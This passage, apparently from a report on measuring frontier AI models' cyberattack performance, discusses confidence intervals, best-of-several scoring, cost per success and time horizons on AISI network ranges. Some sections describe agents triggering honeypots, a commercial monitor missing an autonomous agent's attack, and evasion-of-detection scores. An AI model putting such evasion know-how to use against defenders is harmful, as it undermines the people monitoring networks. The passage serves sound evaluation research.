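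Some planning results also count failures more strictly than an agent's success rate does. To handle large networks, Speicher and colleagues look for the single sequence of actions most likely to work, and count the attack as failed if any action in it fails. Suppose an attacker needs two exploits in a row, each works half the time, and her budget allows three attempts. The single sequence succeeds 25% of the time. If she can retry a failed exploit, and each retry independently works half the time, she succeeds 50% of the time. An agent on a range can recover from a failed command, so its success rate should be compared with the 50% figure.

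### What three successes in ten can establish

A model that finishes 3 runs out of 10 doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of finishing. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 100% to 100% for a model that succeeds every time, which is far too narrow after only 12 runs. The Wilson interval avoids this problem.

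| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The two versions of Mythos Preview may well differ in ability, but their finishing rates are weak evidence of this. If they were equally able and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would happen about 37% of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version never did, and this is better evidence that the later version is more able.

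AISI also reported in May that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, either model's true success rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%, so one could be several times more reliable than the other.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, which gives no reason to think either is more reliable. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer, since AISI says Sol never solved the range. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the probability that all three failures among the 15 attempts would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 455.

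Comparing 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy with 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones is harder, because both the model and the network changed, and the intervals don't show how much each change contributed. The argument that the newer model is stronger depends on AISI's judgement that Zero Energy is the harder range.

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. They would be too narrow if one run left material behind that helped a later one, as happened in AISI's July test. They also reflect only chance variation between runs on one network with one harness. A hundred more runs on Zero Energy would narrow its interval but wouldn't show how the model would do on any other network.

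### The best of several runs

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But the 30% is uncertain. A true rate of 11% would make the chance over three runs about 30%, and a true rate of 60% would make it about 94%.

McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter rule to guard against lucky successes. They count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. They report reach separately from reliability (how often the model solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). The choice of rule matters most when the success rate is low.

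| True success rate per run | At least one success in three runs | At least two successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 8% |
| 30% | 66% | 47% |
| 60% | 94% | 91% |

Liu and colleagues publish both an average score and a best-of-three score, which counts every machine the model took in at least one of three runs. On the company networks, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% (13 of the 41 scored machines) and had a best-of-three score of 43.9% (18 machines).

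If GPT-5.5 had had the same 31.7% chance of taking each machine in every run, it would have taken about 28 different machines across the three runs. It took only 18 because it kept succeeding on the same ones. On average, it took each of those 18 in more than two of the three runs, and it never took the other 23. The formula applies to repeated attempts at one target, so using it with an average score over easy and hard targets would badly overstate what more attempts could achieve.

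The web results varied more. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities per run and 28.2%, or 31, across three runs combined. It found 14 of those once and 17 more than once. The published percentages imply that it found five of the 17 in all three runs and 12 in two. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case on one of the networks, where GPT-5.5 failed to break into a server with a standard tool in one run but got in with an exploit it wrote itself in another.

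Variation like this can change a ranking. On a single attempt at the networks, Qwen 3.7 Max scored 19.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.2%. Averaged over three attempts, Opus 4.7 scored higher, at 15.0% to Qwen's 13.0%. Opus 4.7's figures leave out its refusals, which makes the comparison even less certain.

Three attempts also use three times the budget, so a best-of-three score should not be compared with another model's score from one attempt. Splitting a fixed budget across several attempts can help or hurt. On The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens use as much as one run of 100 million, but no model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million, so the ten short runs would probably all fail. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent changes its environment as it works, as it does when it attacks a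 network.

A real attacker might not get three independent attempts. If the defenders noticed the first attempt, they could change passwords or close the way in, and the second would be less likely to succeed.

### Time and money on Zero Energy

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, compared with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run is the best of 12, and it would probably have been faster if AISI had run the model 100 times. Both figures matter to an organisation estimating how long it would have to respond to such an attack, since half the runs took less than the median time.

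Both Astra models cost about $10 or $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than GPT-6 Astra mostly because it finished sooner.

Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing the test with building it. A fair comparison with people would need human experts to attack the same network from the same starting point.

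For models that sometimes fail, Irregular has proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each come to at most 333 million tokens per success with three successes, and at most 167 million with six. AISI and Irregular found that the figure first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can use the lowest point to choose an economical budget, though it isn't necessarily the budget at which the model can do the most.

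The cost of the model also leaves out staff time. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes using AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform. One model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000, but it took staff from three teams two weeks. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up but needed the most human time in the end, because experienced engineers had to sort the serious findings from the rest.

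### Detection, the cost that most scores leave out

Sarraute and colleagues' model penalizes detection, but AISI wrote in July that its ranges still had no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent's score there doesn't depend on how many it triggers.

Even a small risk of detection can matter over a long attack. Suppose each action has the same independent chance of being detected and ending the attack. An agent gets through 500 actions undetected about 61% of the time if that chance is 0.1%, but less than 1% of the time if it is 1%. Real alarms are not this regular, but an agent's success rate could be much higher on an unmonitored range than on a monitored one.

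The published evidence suggests that agents are often noisy. Agents on AgentCyberRange triggered honeypots and left warning messages in the logs. Liu and colleagues give no counts of either, so readers can't compare the systems or add their own penalty. Some of the networks have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins, so detection can lower a score by making the rest of the attack harder.

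The instructions may explain some of the noise. Liu and colleagues tell the agents to "iterate aggressively" and say that taking more machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one, so the agents have little reason to be quiet. Their logs show how they behave when noise isn't penalized, and they may be able to work much more quietly if asked.

The number of alerts an agent sets off also depends on the monitoring system. During AISI's test of its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to use other credentials. The same attack would therefore have been penalized for detection only under the more advanced system. Any score that includes detection has to be reported with the monitor that produced the alerts.

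Some evaluators test evasion separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on evasion tasks they scored 52% and 51%. The newer model was better at attacking but not noticeably better at evading detection, a difference that counting steps or machines would not have shown.

### Converting results into human working time

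In its May 2026 post, AISI measures time horizons in human expert time, a unit that people outside the field can understand. AISI sets the required reliability at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

This figure measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or take all day.

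The post also reports AISI's February estimate that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold growth per year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

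The method depends on several assumptions:

- The human times are right. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If every time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. If only the times for long tasks were wrong, the doubling time would be wrong as well.
- The suite has enough long tasks. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't show where its reliability starts to fall.
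- Human time is a good guide to difficulty for a model. AISI acknowledges exceptions in both directions.
- The tasks resemble the work of interest. They are self-contained, unlike an attack on a whole network.

The token limit has a large effect too. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands for a task that takes a person a minute to millions for one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure seems to be partly an extrapolation.

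The higher limit also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. Two evaluators with the same models and tasks could therefore get different estimates of the current horizon and its growth rate by choosing different limits.

None of this shows how to convert a partial score on a range into human hours. Scored steps can differ so much in length that an evaluator would need to time people on each step to get that figure.
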